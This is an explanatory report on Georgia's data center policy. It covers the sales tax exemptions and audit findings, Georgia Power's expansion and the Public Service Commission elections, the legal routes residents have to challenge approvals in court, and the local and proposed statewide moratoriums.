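Georgia also exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on computer equipment and some building materials. Legislators created the main exemption in 2018 and required minimum levels of investment and job creation. A second exemption covers companies that buy computer equipment in bulk. A company that meets the conditions doesn't need a vote by the city where it builds to receive an exemption, even though the exemptions also cover local sales tax. Residents who object have to persuade legislators to change the law.

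Estimates of the cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $2.5 billion, largely because they cover different years, taxes and exemptions.

| Period | Estimated tax forgone | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $474.2 million | Main exemption, state tax only |
| Fiscal year 2025 | More than $1 billion | Both exemptions, state and local tax |
| Calendar year 2026 | $625.1 million | Main exemption, state tax only |
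| Fiscal year 2026, first estimate | $327 million | Both exemptions, state and local tax |
| Fiscal year 2026, revised estimate | $2.5 billion | Both exemptions, state and local tax |

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026) gives both estimates for fiscal year 2026. State budget planners raised their estimate by 664 percent in eight months because companies were buying far more equipment than the planners had expected. The scope in the table comes from the newspaper's description of earlier state reports.

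The $474.2 million figure comes from the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), which gives it for fiscal year 2025. The Georgia Governor's Office of Planning and Budget applies the same figure to calendar year 2025 and projects that it will rise to $625.1 million in 2026 and $866.7 million in 2030.

Local tax accounts for part of the remaining gap. *Fiscal Note Senate Bill 408* (2026), from the Georgia Governor's Office of Planning and Budget, uses an average local sales tax rate of 3.49 percent, on top of the state's 4 percent. At those rates, the main exemption would cost state and local governments together about $1.2 billion in 2026. The second exemption probably explains much of the other $1.3 billion, along with differences in timing and method. The $2.5 billion figure is the best guide to the total, but not all of it is money missing from the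 state budget.

### Would the data centers have come anyway?

The state audit's most important finding is that 70 percent of data center construction would have happened without the main exemption. University of Georgia researchers prepared the analysis. In the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2022), they had concluded nearly the opposite, that 90 percent of the data centers would not have been in Georgia without the exemption.

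The newer estimate rests on better evidence. In 2022 the exemption had no record of use, so the researchers relied on a few studies of comparable programs. By 2025, according to the Carl Vinson Institute of Government, they had state data on 34 data centers that had used or applied for the exemption, and figures on data centers in all 50 states. They used these to build a statistical model. The 70 percent figure is still an estimate of what companies would have done under a different law.

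The researchers credited the exemption with the other 30 percent of activity. In fiscal year 2025 this came to 8,505 jobs from construction, 1,641 from operations, and about $1.26 billion in value added to the state's economy. It also brought the state $41.5 million in tax, less than nine cents for each dollar forgone. Supporters can therefore correctly say that the economy grew by more than the exemption cost, and opponents that the state treasury lost money.

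The industry gives much larger numbers. Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition said data centers pay more than $1.8 billion in state and local taxes and support more than 176,000 jobs in Georgia, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Break Survives Georgia Income, Property Tax Push* (2026). Those totals include data centers that would have come anyway. But even if the audit's 10,146 jobs represent only 30 percent of the total, the total would be about 34,000. The 176,000 figure must therefore include many other jobs, perhaps at suppliers and businesses where data center workers spend their wages.

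Local property tax is the strongest part of the economic case for data centers. Christopher Kimm, an executive at the data center operator Equinix, argued that the sales tax exemption moves revenue from the state to local governments, because the exempt equipment is still subject to property tax. The audit's typical metro Atlanta campus, worth more than $2 billion, would owe $33.6 million a year in property tax. Local tax breaks would cut that by $5.9 million, leaving nearly $28 million a year from a campus that brings few employees or schoolchildren to the area.

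This works only if officials value the property correctly. Fulton County reassessed its data centers in 2026 after homeowners complained that they were paying more than their share of taxes, according to WSB-TV's *Fulton County targets data centers with $5 billion tax assessment* (2026). Hansen reports that the county valued the data centers' real estate at $3.8 billion, more than five times the previous year's figure, and their equipment at $4.2 billion, up 261 percent. New buildings explain some of the increase, but homeowners had good reason to ask for a review.

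New revenue from data centers may help residents. Fulton's proposed $1.48 billion budget for 2027 keeps the county tax rate flat, and residents could comment on it at a hearing on December 2, 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Fulton’s 2027 budget rides data center wave*). A budget hearing is one of the few places where people can discuss how officials should spend data center money, rather than whether to accept it.

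### Two failed attempts to end the exemption

In 2024 legislators passed House Bill 1192, which would have suspended the exemption for large data centers. Governor Brian Kemp vetoed it, saying the change would be abrupt and could undermine investment. Legislators had extended the exemption to 2031 only two years earlier, so companies had some reason to rely on it. Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, had made this argument in an opinion piece urging a veto, warning that a suspension would send the wrong message to every business that needs to make large, long-term investments.

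Opponents tried again in 2026 with Senate Bill 408, which would have ended the exemption on January 1, 2027, five years early. Senate Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte backed repeal, citing the audit's 70 percent finding and saying companies would come for Georgia's low taxes and business climate, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Business groups replied that companies would follow the generous incentives in neighboring states. At least 37 states have some incentive for data centers, so Georgia does risk losing projects, though the audit suggests the risk is smaller than the industry says.

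Senate Bill 410, by Republican Matt Brass, got further than any other repeal. Senators hoped to use the money to help pay for income tax cuts, but the House left the exemption out of the final package in early April. Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms has since proposed pausing the incentives.

### What the Public Service Commission decides

The Public Service Commission (PSC) has five elected members, who regulate Georgia Power's rates and decide whether the company can add power plants. The commission doesn't approve individual data centers or set rates for city-owned utilities such as Marietta's.

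Georgia Power is set to add roughly 13 gigawatts of supply, mostly for data centers, which would nearly double its generating fleet. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that the company expects to spend more than $52 billion on the expansion through 2030. In 2025 the commission changed the billing rules for very large customers. The commission and the company say the new rules make data centers pay their full share.

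Consumer groups are not convinced and fear that households will have to pay for power plants if data centers use less electricity than expected or never open. Liz Coyle of Georgia Watch called the expansion speculative. Senate Bill 34 originally would have banned Georgia Power from charging residential customers for any cost of serving data centers. Georgia Power and the Data Center Coalition opposed it, and a committee replaced its text with wording they preferred. Neither version passed in 2026.

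Georgia Power has frozen its base rates for three years and promises a typical household $8.50 a month in "downward pressure" from 2029. Bills could still rise. If other costs would have added $20 to a monthly bill, for example, it would go up by $11.50 instead. The company later promised $15 a month from its deal to supply OpenAI's data center, but the contract was entirely redacted, according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power’s regulator* (2026), so outsiders can't use it to check the figure.

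People can speak during public comment periods at Public Service Commission meetings. *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (Swartz, 2026) reports that some have condemned the commissioners to their faces and a few have been thrown out. The commission still approved an expansion that relies heavily on natural gas. It works partly like a court, so specific evidence about costs or demand should be more useful to it than a complaint about one building. Residents can argue that their bills are too high, but the commission can't change where a data center is built.

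### How voters changed the commission

The public has influenced the PSC most clearly through elections. In November 2025, Democrats Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson defeated two Republican incumbents. The commission had approved six rate increases in three years, which together added $43 a month to the average household's bill.

On November 3, 2026, voters gave Hubbard a full six-year term and elected another Democrat, Shelia Edwards. Industry-friendly groups spent more than $3 million supporting her opponent, Josh Tolbert, while climate groups raised more than $2 million for Democratic candidates. Democrats will hold three of the five seats from January 2027, their first majority in more than 20 years according to Swartz, or in 30 years according to Fortune.

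Hubbard wants to begin with a series of hearings on why bills are high and how to lower them. Residents would have a better chance to discuss data centers' effect on rates there than in a few minutes at the end of a case about something else. He and his colleagues also plan to examine Georgia Power's coming requests more closely. But Kristin Phillips, who studies the commission at Emory University, doesn't expect an immediate effect on household budgets.

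The company is confident that it can work with the new members. *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings* (Swartz, 2026) reports that data centers and manufacturers drove the third-quarter profits of Southern Company, Georgia Power's parent. Southern's chief executive, Chris Womack, points to the rate freeze as evidence that customers benefit from growth too. Voters were clearly unhappy about their bills, but Democrats also did well across the country on election night, so the result wasn't a referendum on data centers alone.

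### Air permits and water supplies

The Georgia Environmental Protection Division handles state air pollution permits, including those for backup generators. It decides whether a project meets environmental rules, not whether the community wants it. A resident may get a stricter permit by showing that an application underestimates a generator's emissions, but probably not by arguing that the land should stay rural, because that is a zoning question.

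The chance to comment can also come late in a project, as it did with the Forest Park developer's request to build beside streams. An objection at that stage may change the design or how a stream is protected, but it is unlikely to make the developer abandon the site.

A data center that takes more than 100,000 gallons of water a day directly from a river or well needs a state withdrawal permit. One that buys water from a local utility doesn't, because the utility already holds the permit for its supply. The important decision is then the utility's promise to serve the site, which may be a letter from staff or a contract approved by the utility's board.

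Board meetings are open to the public, but state zoning law doesn't require a sign, a newspaper notice or a hearing for a water contract. Residents who want a limit on peak use or a requirement for closed-loop cooling need to ask before the utility commits itself. In Douglas County, residents couldn't read the amounts in Google's agreement afterwards.

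## Can residents overturn an approval in court?

Residents can overturn an approval in court, and their best chance is usually to show that officials broke a rule on notice or hearings. But they have only 30 days to sue, they must show that the decision harms them in particular, and officials who lose over procedure can often vote again. Residents challenged data center approvals or zoning rules in at least five Georgia counties in 2025 and 2026, but no judge appears to have ruled for them yet.

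### The 30-day deadline

Section 36-66-5.1 of the Georgia Code, part of the Zoning Procedures Law, sets out how to challenge a zoning decision. Under the version passed in 2022, an opponent must sue within 30 days of the written decision, in the superior court of the county where the land is. The opponent must name the applicant as a defendant, so neighbors usually face the developer's lawyers as well as the local government's. Legislators amended the law in 2025, so anyone planning a suit would need to check the current wording.

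Residents have 30 days to challenge an approval in court, which is little time to find a lawyer, raise money and study the file. Opponents of the Burkhalter Road data center in Statesboro sued on September 17, 2026, the last day they could if the deadline ran from the council's vote on August 18.

Complaining to the city does not extend the 30-day deadline to sue. In College Park, just south of Atlanta, an opponent of a large battery storage project wrote to city officials asking for a public hearing and got no answer, according to the lawsuit that followed. Judge Scott McAfee dismissed the suit in February 2025 because the plaintiffs had missed the deadline, Energy-Storage.news reported.

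The deadline is especially hard on neighbors of a by-right project, because the decision they most want to challenge may be an ordinance that officials adopted years before anyone proposed a data center.

### What a lawsuit puts on hold

Once an opponent sues, the law halts all "legal proceedings in furtherance of" the disputed decision. The local government can lift the halt only by certifying that delay would put life or property in imminent peril. Statesboro's city attorney said a lawsuit had frozen work on the special use permit that a data center still needs, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Action on data center special permit frozen by lawsuit, says city attorney* (2026).

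A lawsuit can give residents some leverage even if they eventually lose, because delay is expensive for a developer. A weak case can also hold up a landowner who followed every rule.

A lawsuit doesn't always stop a project. Effingham County commissioners approved OpenAI's site plan in November 2026 while three suits were pending, and site preparation continued (Van Brimmer, 2026, *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast*). The phrase "legal proceedings" seems to cover a later permit vote, but it may not cover work that a developer already has permission to do.

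### New evidence or the existing record

A judge reviews a rezoning differently from a special use permit. A rezoning, like a text amendment, is a legislative decision, and the court considers it afresh. Both sides can introduce evidence that officials never saw, such as a new sound study.

The judge presumes that the rezoning is valid. To defeat it on the merits, a challenger needs "clear and convincing evidence," a higher standard than showing that a claim is probably true. The challenger must prove that the zoning significantly harms them and has no substantial relation to public health, safety, morality or general welfare.

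A neighbor might prove the harm with evidence from a good acoustic engineer. The other half of the test is much harder to meet, because a county that expects tens of millions of dollars a year for schools and roads has an obvious public purpose. The statute also describes challenges to "maintaining the existing zoning" or to unwanted conditions, which fits an owner who was denied a rezoning better than a neighbor who wants the old zoning back.

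For a special use permit, by contrast, the judge looks only at the record officials had when they voted. A resident who told the council she was worried about noise can't bring in an engineer afterwards to prove her point. Because she may have only a minute or two to speak, she would do better to submit her evidence in writing before the hearing closes. Opponents in Statesboro can still do this when the permit comes up.

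### Which neighbors have standing

Georgia courts hear a neighbor's zoning challenge only if the neighbor has standing, meaning enough at stake to bring the case. Under a test that judges developed, the neighbor must have a substantial interest in the decision and face special harm that similar property owners don't share.

Local governments use this test as a defense. When residents sued Twiggs County, in central Georgia, over a data center, the county denied that the residents had a "substantial interest" or would suffer special injury (Rocha, 2026, *Data center ‘gold rush’ pits local officials’ hunt for new revenue*). One plaintiff, Nancy Lubeck, lives less than two miles from the site.

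The 19 plaintiffs in the suit over Project Sail in Coweta County include owners of adjoining land. They allege that blasting will damage wells and homes, and that construction noise and falling property values will hurt them, WSB-TV reported. A cracked well is a good example of special harm. Yvonne Cole Boone, the South Fulton homeowner six miles from a proposed data center, would have a weaker case because most of her concerns apply to the whole city.

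The test prevents many people who speak at hearings from suing, but without it any resident who opposed an approval could challenge it in court. Groups can reduce the risk of dismissal by suing alongside people who live close to the site. The nonprofit in the Statesboro case, Coastal Communities United, sued with individual residents.

### Why a missed step is easier to prove

The "clear and convincing" standard applies to challenges to the substance of an approval. A judge can decide whether a county published its notice on time by checking the dates, without considering whether the data center is good for the county. Georgia courts have voided approvals because a notice ran one day too early and, in *Hoechstetter*, because elected officials learned almost nothing from the hearing.

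Residents can also challenge an approval over an official's conflict of interest. In a 1984 case, one commissioner sold a zoning applicant all the sand used in the applicant's business, and another did all the applicant's gutter work. The Georgia Supreme Court found this sufficient evidence of fraud and corruption in the vote, according to *Key Issues In Making Zoning & Land Use Decisions*. Private meetings with a developer are much weaker evidence than a financial tie.

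A procedural win may not last, because officials can publish a correct notice, hold a proper hearing and approve the project again. Procedural flaws can also undo rules that residents want. GPB (2025) reported that Jones County, near Macon, passed limits on data centers in September 2025 and rescinded them in November because of doubts about whether it had passed them legally.

### The neighbors' lawsuits in Georgia

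The table lists suits over approvals, zoning rules and a land deal. None has a reported ruling on its main claims.

| Place | Filed | What residents challenge | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twiggs County | September 25, 2025 | Rezoning of nearly 300 acres | County denied the claims in December 2025 |
| Jones County | 2026 | New data center ordinance of January 16, 2026 | Suit filed |
| Coweta County | May 5, 2026 | Rezoning for Project Sail | Commissioners declined to comment because of the case |
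| Effingham County | September 2, 2026 | Ordinance allowing data centers in industrial districts | Pending in mid-November |
| Statesboro | September 17, 2026 | Rezoning on Burkhalter Road | City and property owners asked the court to dismiss |
| Effingham County | September 21, 2026 | Development authority's handling of the OpenAI land deal | Residents' side asked in October for a ruling without a trial |
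| Effingham County | November 2026 | Alleged racketeering and conspiracy | Pending in mid-November |

In the first Effingham suit, three residents say the county held no public hearing before changing its ordinance to allow data centers on industrial land. They say the county's own rules require two hearings, one more than state law. The change spared OpenAI a rezoning hearing. Commissioners gave the ordinance final approval on August 4, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Residents Sue Over Data Center Zoning Change* (2026). That was two weeks after the development authority had approved its agreement with OpenAI.

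If the residents can prove this, they have a strong case, but winning it might not stop the data center. They ask the court to throw out the ordinance, not to halt construction. *Citizen-led lawsuit challenges zoning for OpenAI Georgia data center* (Lee, 2026) quotes their attorney, Greg Gilluly, as saying they sued "to attack the process here." If the county loses, it could hold the hearings and adopt the ordinance again. The county does not comment on pending litigation.

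The other two Effingham suits rely on different laws. The September 21 case accuses the development authority of violating Georgia's open-government laws, according to the Effingham Herald's *Second Lawsuit Targets Effingham IDA Over OpenAI Data Center* (2026). The Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Plaintiffs Ask Judge to Void Land Deal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the judge in October to void the land deal. This suit seems a more direct threat to the project than the zoning case, because OpenAI needs the land. The third suit, which names OpenAI and several government officials, alleges racketeering, according to WSB-TV's *OpenAI accused of racketeering, conspiracy over Georgia data center plan* (2026), and that will be much harder to prove than a missing hearing.

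Twiggs County residents who sued to stop a data center say the rezoning sign stood in the wrong place. They also argue that the county's own rules required a regional review, even though the state had paused those reviews for data centers. The county's attorney read the rules differently and told commissioners they could proceed. The developer, Ken Loeber, said the suit would not delay the project, according to The Macon Melody's *Concerned Twiggs residents sue to stop data center* (2025).

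Coweta's plaintiffs make a similar argument about regional review. They say a new review was required after the developer changed its request from light industrial to full industrial zoning in January 2026. They also say the original review wrongly placed the site outside a significant groundwater recharge area, where rain replenishes underground water. Other claims concern the county's land use plan and allegedly improper communications with developers, according to The Citizen's *Coweta Residents Sue to Block Project Sail Data Center* (2026). County voters could make the case moot by repealing the rezoning in January 2027.

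The Jones County suit most closely resembles the "done deal" complaint in South Fulton. After rescinding its first rules, the county held hearings on a new ordinance and passed it 5–0. Residents call those hearings "shams" meant to approve an outcome officials had already chosen, according to 41NBC's *Jones County residents file lawsuit challenging M-2 data center ordinance* (2026). A judge can check whether a hearing took place and whether people could speak, but proving that commissioners had already made up their minds is much harder.

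Neighbors can also sue over damage after a data center is built. Several homeowners in Newton County, east of Atlanta, have accused Meta and others of tainting their water, according to *Georgia families sue Meta, accuse its data center of tainting their water* (Jackson and Hansen, 2026). Such a case might bring compensation, but it doesn't challenge the zoning.

### Virginia's Prince William Digital Gateway

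The clearest victory for neighbors of a data center comes from Virginia. In December 2023, Prince William County approved rezonings for 37 data centers on about 2,100 acres beside Manassas National Battlefield Park. Twelve homeowners from the Oak Valley neighborhood sued in January 2024. They argued that the county's newspaper notices ran at the wrong times and that people couldn't see the relevant documents when the first notice appeared, according to WTOP's *Judge voids Digital Gateway rezoning in Prince William County*.

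On August 7, 2025, Judge Kimberly Irving voided the rezoning and told officials to redo the vote, The Washington Times (2025) reported. A three-judge panel of the Virginia Court of Appeals has since upheld her decision. The panel agreed that the county had acted unlawfully by rushing the votes without properly advertising them or making the text available, according to *Virginia Court of Appeals Deals Blow to Data Center Complex* by the American Battlefield Trust, a conservation group that opposes the project.

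Other suits against the same development failed. In 2023, judges dismissed two because the plaintiffs lacked standing, according to WTOP's *Judge dismisses second Gainesville group’s suit seeking to block Digital Gateway* (2023). FXBG Advance's *Digital Gateway lawsuit dismissed in Prince William Circuit Court* reports that another judge threw out a suit by nine residents and the trust before trial, dismissing all ten counts. The plaintiffs appealed.

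A suit like Oak Valley's could succeed in Georgia, because judges there have been as strict about notice dates as Virginia's. But Virginia's rulings don't bind Georgia's courts, and Georgia's notice law doesn't require the full text of a proposal to be ready when the notice is published. The Oak Valley homeowners waited about 19 months for their first ruling.

### When a developer's rights become fixed

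Even if residents persuade officials to change the rules, the change may come too late to stop a particular project. Under Georgia law, a landowner can acquire a vested right to build by spending substantial money in reliance on the existing zoning and on assurances from zoning officials, or by submitting a proper permit application before the rules change. The owner can then get a permit even if the new rules would forbid the project.

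Several decisions summarized in *Key Issues In Making Zoning & Land Use Decisions* limit the rule:

- Buying the land is not enough by itself, and in one case neither was spending $600.
- A permit that officials issued by mistake, in violation of an existing ordinance, gives the holder no fixed right, however much the holder has spent.
- The right belongs to the owner and doesn't pass to a buyer.

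The last limit could matter for data centers, because developers often prepare a site and then sell it. In a 2007 case from Butts County, southeast of Atlanta, builders who had bought lots from a developer had to follow a new minimum house size, even though the developer had already spent money under the old rule.

Shadowbox's dispute with DeKalb County is the main Georgia test of this rule for data centers. The company bought about 155 acres of industrial land in 2021 for a film studio, then decided to build a data center. The county's code didn't mention data centers, so the company asked whether it could build one by right. According to *Letter of Intent to Zoning Board of Appeals* by the company's attorney, Bloom (2026), county planners said yes in writing in June 2023, April 2024 and February 2025, comparing a data center to a communications utility or a warehouse.

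Bloom says Shadowbox has spent about $36.7 million on the data center since July 2024, including $14.7 million after the last assurance. The county's moratorium began in July 2025, nine days before a scheduled meeting about the project, and led staff to refuse the company's application.

The county's staff answered that these communications and expenses didn't create a fixed right, and that the zoning appeals board was the wrong place to argue about one. DeKalb County's *Planning Department Staff Analysis* (2026) recommended rejecting the appeal at a hearing on September 9. Capital B reported that the company and an affiliate have also sued the county. No ruling has been reported.

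Much may depend on a 2022 Georgia Supreme Court case, *Brown v. Carson*. A planning director had confirmed that a property's zoning allowed 9,000-square-foot lots, and the owner spent $83,000. The court held that the confirmation did not give him a fixed right, because he could have read the rule himself. Bloom argues that Shadowbox couldn't have looked up the answer because the code didn't address the issue. This is a good distinction, but the county could reply that its planners misread the code and that their mistake can't create a right to build.

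It would be unfair for a county to encourage a company to spend millions and then change its mind. But if a few emails from planners can commit the county to a project, neighbors may lose their say before they know a company has asked to build.

### When a refused owner sues

Officials who turn down a data center may have to defend that decision too. Under a 1975 Georgia Supreme Court case, *Barrett v. Hamby*, zoning is void if it seriously harms the owner and brings the public relatively little benefit. The owner doesn't have to show that the land is worthless. An owner who is denied a rezoning can therefore argue that the existing zoning is unconstitutional.

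Housing developers have brought such suits for years. In 2023, former governor Roy Barnes sued Cobb County after commissioners refused a request to build homes on his 192-acre farm, according to the AJC's *Former Gov. Roy Barnes sues Cobb County over zoning dispute* (2023). Local governments often have good defenses. The Covington News reported that Newton County won a case over a housing development it had refused. In Bulloch County, a court dismissed an owner's suit after the county argued, among other things, that he had not raised his constitutional objection during the rezoning, according to The Georgia Virtue's *Lawsuit Against Bulloch County Commissioners Over Zoning Decision Dismissed*.

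Defending a lawsuit takes money and staff time even when the county should win, so a commissioner may hesitate to refuse a developer with expensive lawyers. It is hard to know how often this changes a vote. Officials can protect a refusal by tying it to their written standards and to evidence in the record. In August 2026, DeKalb commissioners rejected a special use permit for a 2-million-square-foot data center in Ellenwood. Their planning staff had already recommended denial, which would help the county if the developer challenged the decision.

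### What a suit might cost

There is no good estimate of what residents pay to challenge a data center, but legal fees from another Georgia zoning fight give some idea. After six Morgan County property owners failed to stop the Rivian electric vehicle plant, the state and a development authority sought more than $337,000 in legal fees from them, or about $56,000 each. Judge Stephen Bradley refused in September 2025, finding that the owners' suits were far from frivolous, according to AP's *Georgia judge won't award attorneys fees to governments in lawsuit* (2025). The $337,000 covers only the government's fees in two lawsuits, and the owners also had their own costs.

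## Can a moratorium stop data centers, and can the governor impose one?

A moratorium can stop new data center applications for months or years. It usually doesn't affect projects that officials have already approved, and it covers only land under the control of the local government that adopts it. A governor probably can't impose a full statewide moratorium alone, because Georgia's constitution gives zoning power to cities and counties. The legislature has a stronger claim to that power, but two bills for a statewide pause failed in 2026.

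### What a local moratorium halts

Under most of Georgia's moratoriums, staff must stop accepting applications. In June 2026, Milton's city council unanimously adopted a 30-day pause on data center-related applications at every stage from rezoning to certificates of occupancy, as well as for business licenses, according to the City of Milton's *Council enacts 30-day moratorium on data center-related applications* (2026). City attorney Ken Jarrard wanted the city to be prepared in case it received an application.

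The list of halted approvals matters because a pause on rezonings alone would not stop a by-right project. Troup County, on the Alabama line, stopped accepting almost the same list of applications in September 2025, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Troup County's 90-day pause on data centers*. Fayetteville's pause in January 2026 was narrower, covering annexations, rezonings, variances and conceptual site plans, according to *Georgia Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory. A developer who already had suitable zoning and a site plan could perhaps still have applied for a building permit.

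A moratorium's wording determines how it affects applications already under review. LaGrange, southwest of Atlanta, exempted an existing project on Pegasus Parkway from its 180-day pause. DeKalb County staff refused to review Shadowbox's application because of the county's moratorium, but commissioners voted on another data center, in Ellenwood, while the moratorium was in force. A developer who files a proper application before a pause begins may have a vested right to build under the old rules, which gives officials a reason to impose a pause quickly and with little warning.

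Projects that are already approved generally go ahead despite a moratorium. Clayton County adopted its first pause in September 2025, after residents had raised concerns about recent approvals, including Digital Realty's campus in Forest Park and a TA Realty data center on 35 acres. The pause came too late to stop those two projects, though it could stop later proposals.

### What Georgia's courts require

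Georgia's main case on moratoriums is about billboards. In November 1999 a judge struck down the sign ordinance in Roswell, north of Atlanta. The city council then suspended applications for large signs until January 1, 2000, while it wrote new rules. A billboard company, Outdoor Systems, applied for four signs anyway and asked a court to order the permits. The trial judge held the moratorium void because the city had not given the notice the Zoning Procedures Law requires.

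The Supreme Court of Georgia reversed that ruling in 2001. In *City of Roswell v. Outdoor Systems, Inc.*, Chief Justice Fletcher reasoned that the law requires a hearing only for a final legislative action, and that a pause of about a month was a step toward one. The moratorium was temporary, applied only to signs above a certain size, and responded to a ruling that had left the city without valid rules. A hearing on the pause would have given people no new proposal to discuss. The council held a hearing on the proposed sign rules that December.

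A city or county can therefore adopt a short, reasonable pause without a public hearing. The court didn't set a maximum length, but Fletcher contrasted Roswell's one-month pause with a Minneapolis order that had held up building permits for nine years. Data center moratoriums have lasted far longer than Roswell's. DeKalb's ran for almost 15 months, and the one in Decatur County, in southwest Georgia, has no end date. A local government that has already renewed its pause several times would be safer holding a hearing before the next extension.

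The court also distinguished a 1987 case from Monroe County, where a "moratorium" on commercial development in fact required owners to get the commissioners' permission. A data center pause would raise the same problem if officials could waive it for developers they liked. The City of Savannah's *Savannah data center moratorium ordinance* addresses this problem with written criteria for exceptions and an automatic end date.

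A pause should also have a real purpose, such as giving staff time to write rules. When DeKalb commissioners extended their moratorium in June 2026, Commissioner Nicole Massiah said the county needed to understand the effects of data centers before making decisions that could last for decades. She also said her position had always been "no data centers in District 3 backyards," according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Data center moratorium* (2026). A landowner's attorney would certainly quote that remark to challenge the moratorium, though one commissioner's opinion doesn't make it unlawful.

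Justice Carley dissented in *City of Roswell v. Outdoor Systems, Inc.* He agreed with the trial judge that the moratorium was a zoning decision, and stressed that the law exists to give the public due process when local governments use their zoning power. Landowners have some reason to prefer his view, because a moratorium can prevent them from using their property for a year, and they may have no right to speak before officials adopt it.

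### A bill to limit moratoriums

In 2026, Dixon, Burns and two other state senators proposed much tighter limits in *Senate Bill 611*. The bill would cap a moratorium at 90 days and bar a local government from adopting another of the same type for a year. Officials would have to publish their reasons and supporting evidence at least 45 days before voting. If a moratorium ran longer than 90 days, owners could sue for lost development value, financing costs and some property taxes.

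The bill was mainly about housing. According to its findings, local delays and regulations account for nearly 30 percent of the cost of building a home. Its limits would also have applied to pauses on data centers. The bill appears not to have become law, since cities and counties have continued to renew pauses well beyond 90 days.

The 45-day notice would have given residents and owners time to comment, but it would also have given every developer in the area six weeks to file an application before the pause began. The 90-day limit might have been hard to meet, since DeKalb's staff spent about a year on their data center rules and commissioners still rejected the last draft. But the senators were right that repeated extensions can turn a temporary halt into something close to a ban, without the hearing a ban would require.

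### A county's pause stops at the city line

Bulloch County, west of Savannah, and its largest city, Statesboro, have followed opposite policies on data centers. The county first paused permits in February 2026. On September 1, commissioners rejected a permanent ban by 4 to 3, according to Direct Message News' *Bulloch County, Georgia did not reject a data center ban* (2026), but kept the moratorium. On December 1, they held a public hearing and extended it for another six months. Only three commissioners voted, the minimum needed for a decision, and all supported the extension, according to Statesboro Herald's *Bulloch commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months* (2026).

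The county's moratorium applies only to land outside city limits. Statesboro adopted rules allowing data centers by special permit in June, and in August it rezoned the Burkhalter Road site for one. Someone living just outside Statesboro could therefore still have a data center built nearby, even if county commissioners had stopped every one they could.

A county moratorium may not stop a data center if a city annexes the site. At Statesboro's hearing in June, Steve McDaniel worried that the city would annex county land for a data center, and said people didn't seem to have much say, according to The Georgia Virtue. Monroe County, between Atlanta and Macon, adopted a moratorium in December 2025, largely because of opposition to the Forsyth technology campus. The site is now inside the City of Forsyth, which approved the rezoning in early February 2026, while the county's moratorium was still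 in force.

WSB-TV's *Cobb County commission extends data center moratorium 180 days* (2026) appeared on August 12, the same day Marietta's council approved the Prime Storage data center inside Cobb County. The commissioners had extended the moratorium "on consent," which usually means a single vote on a list of routine items without separate debate.

### Metro Atlanta's moratoriums in December 2026

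In June 2026, Thompson Hine listed at least 12 Georgia jurisdictions with moratoriums, several of which have since reached their end dates. The table gives the latest known status in and around metro Atlanta.

| Place | End date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta | December 31, 2027 | In force |
| Carroll County | June 2027 | In force |
| Cherokee County | About mid-February 2027 | In force |
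| Cobb County, outside its cities | Early February 2027 or later | In force |
| Clayton County | December 31, 2026, at the latest | Due to end, with no extension reported |
| Newton County | October 7, 2026 | No extension or new rules reported |
| DeKalb County, outside its cities | September 30, 2026 | No extension or new rules reported |
| Milton | Mid-July 2026 | No later vote reported |
| Covington | July 4, 2026 | No new rules reported |
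| Roswell | April 12, 2026 | No new rules reported |
| Social Circle | Before May 2026 | Special use permit required, even in industrial districts |
| Fayetteville | March 5, 2026, or earlier | New data centers banned in every zoning district |
| Coweta County | November 3, 2025 | Data center ordinance adopted in December 2025 |

Marietta's moratorium is the longest of those still in force. When the council extended it in November, it also put aside a proposal to change the city's zoning rules on industrial uses and special permits, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta city extends data center moratorium through end of 2027* (2026). The extension gives the city another year to decide what the permanent rules will be.

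Cherokee County, north of Atlanta, adopted a 30-day moratorium on data centers in July and added 180 days in August. WSB-TV's *Data center moratorium more than doubled after metro Atlanta commission vote* (2026) reports that the county had no data center ordinance and no pending applications. This is the easiest kind of moratorium to defend, because no applicant was waiting for a decision and staff could write rules without pressure from a particular developer.

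DeKalb County is the most uncertain case. Its first pause, of 100 days, passed 4 to 3 in July 2025, according to Bisnow's *DeKalb County Joins Neighbors With Temporary Data Center Ban*. Commissioners extended it several times, most recently by 5 to 2 on June 9, 2026. Two weeks later they rejected the rules the pause was meant to give them time to write. Unless they have extended the pause past September 30 or adopted something else, DeKalb has returned to a code that doesn't mention data centers and that its own planners have read as allowing them. Residents and developers would need to confirm with the county which rules now apply.

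South Fulton is on neither Thompson Hine's list nor the *Georgia Moratoria* inventory. If the city has no moratorium, the residents who met there in November would gain more than most from a statewide one.

Local moratoriums often lead to permanent rules, which GPB's *Wave of data center ordinances sweep through Ga. counties* (2025) describes as the natural next step. Of the ten moratoriums the inventory lists as having ended by late April 2026, four led to permanent rules or a ban, and four expired with no extension or new ordinance on record. Of the other two, Newton County replaced its first moratorium with a longer one, and Jones County had to start again after it gave faulty notice of its zoning rules.

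### What Keisha Lance Bottoms has promised

During her campaign for governor, Bottoms called for a statewide pause on new data centers, which residents in South Fulton understood to mean one year. According to Bunch, she described it as an "opportunity to reassess" and said the state had not been forthright about the likely effects. In September she said Georgia should stop until it understood what data centers would do to consumers and communities (Bluestein, 2026, *Bottoms, Jackson clash over data centers. Both have history with the industry*). U.S. Senator Raphael Warnock also backed a statewide moratorium after visiting OpenAI's site in Effingham County (Buis, 2026, *Data Center Debate Draws Contrast Between Democrats and GOP in Georgia*).

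Her first detailed statement after the election was more limited. Speaking to legislators in Athens in early December, Bottoms promised an executive order pausing tax incentives for data centers and said she would ask lawmakers to repeal the sales tax exemption on their equipment. She didn't mention a construction moratorium, though her aides say she remains committed to it, according to *Data center crackdown emerges as Keisha Lance Bottoms’ first big test* (Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026).

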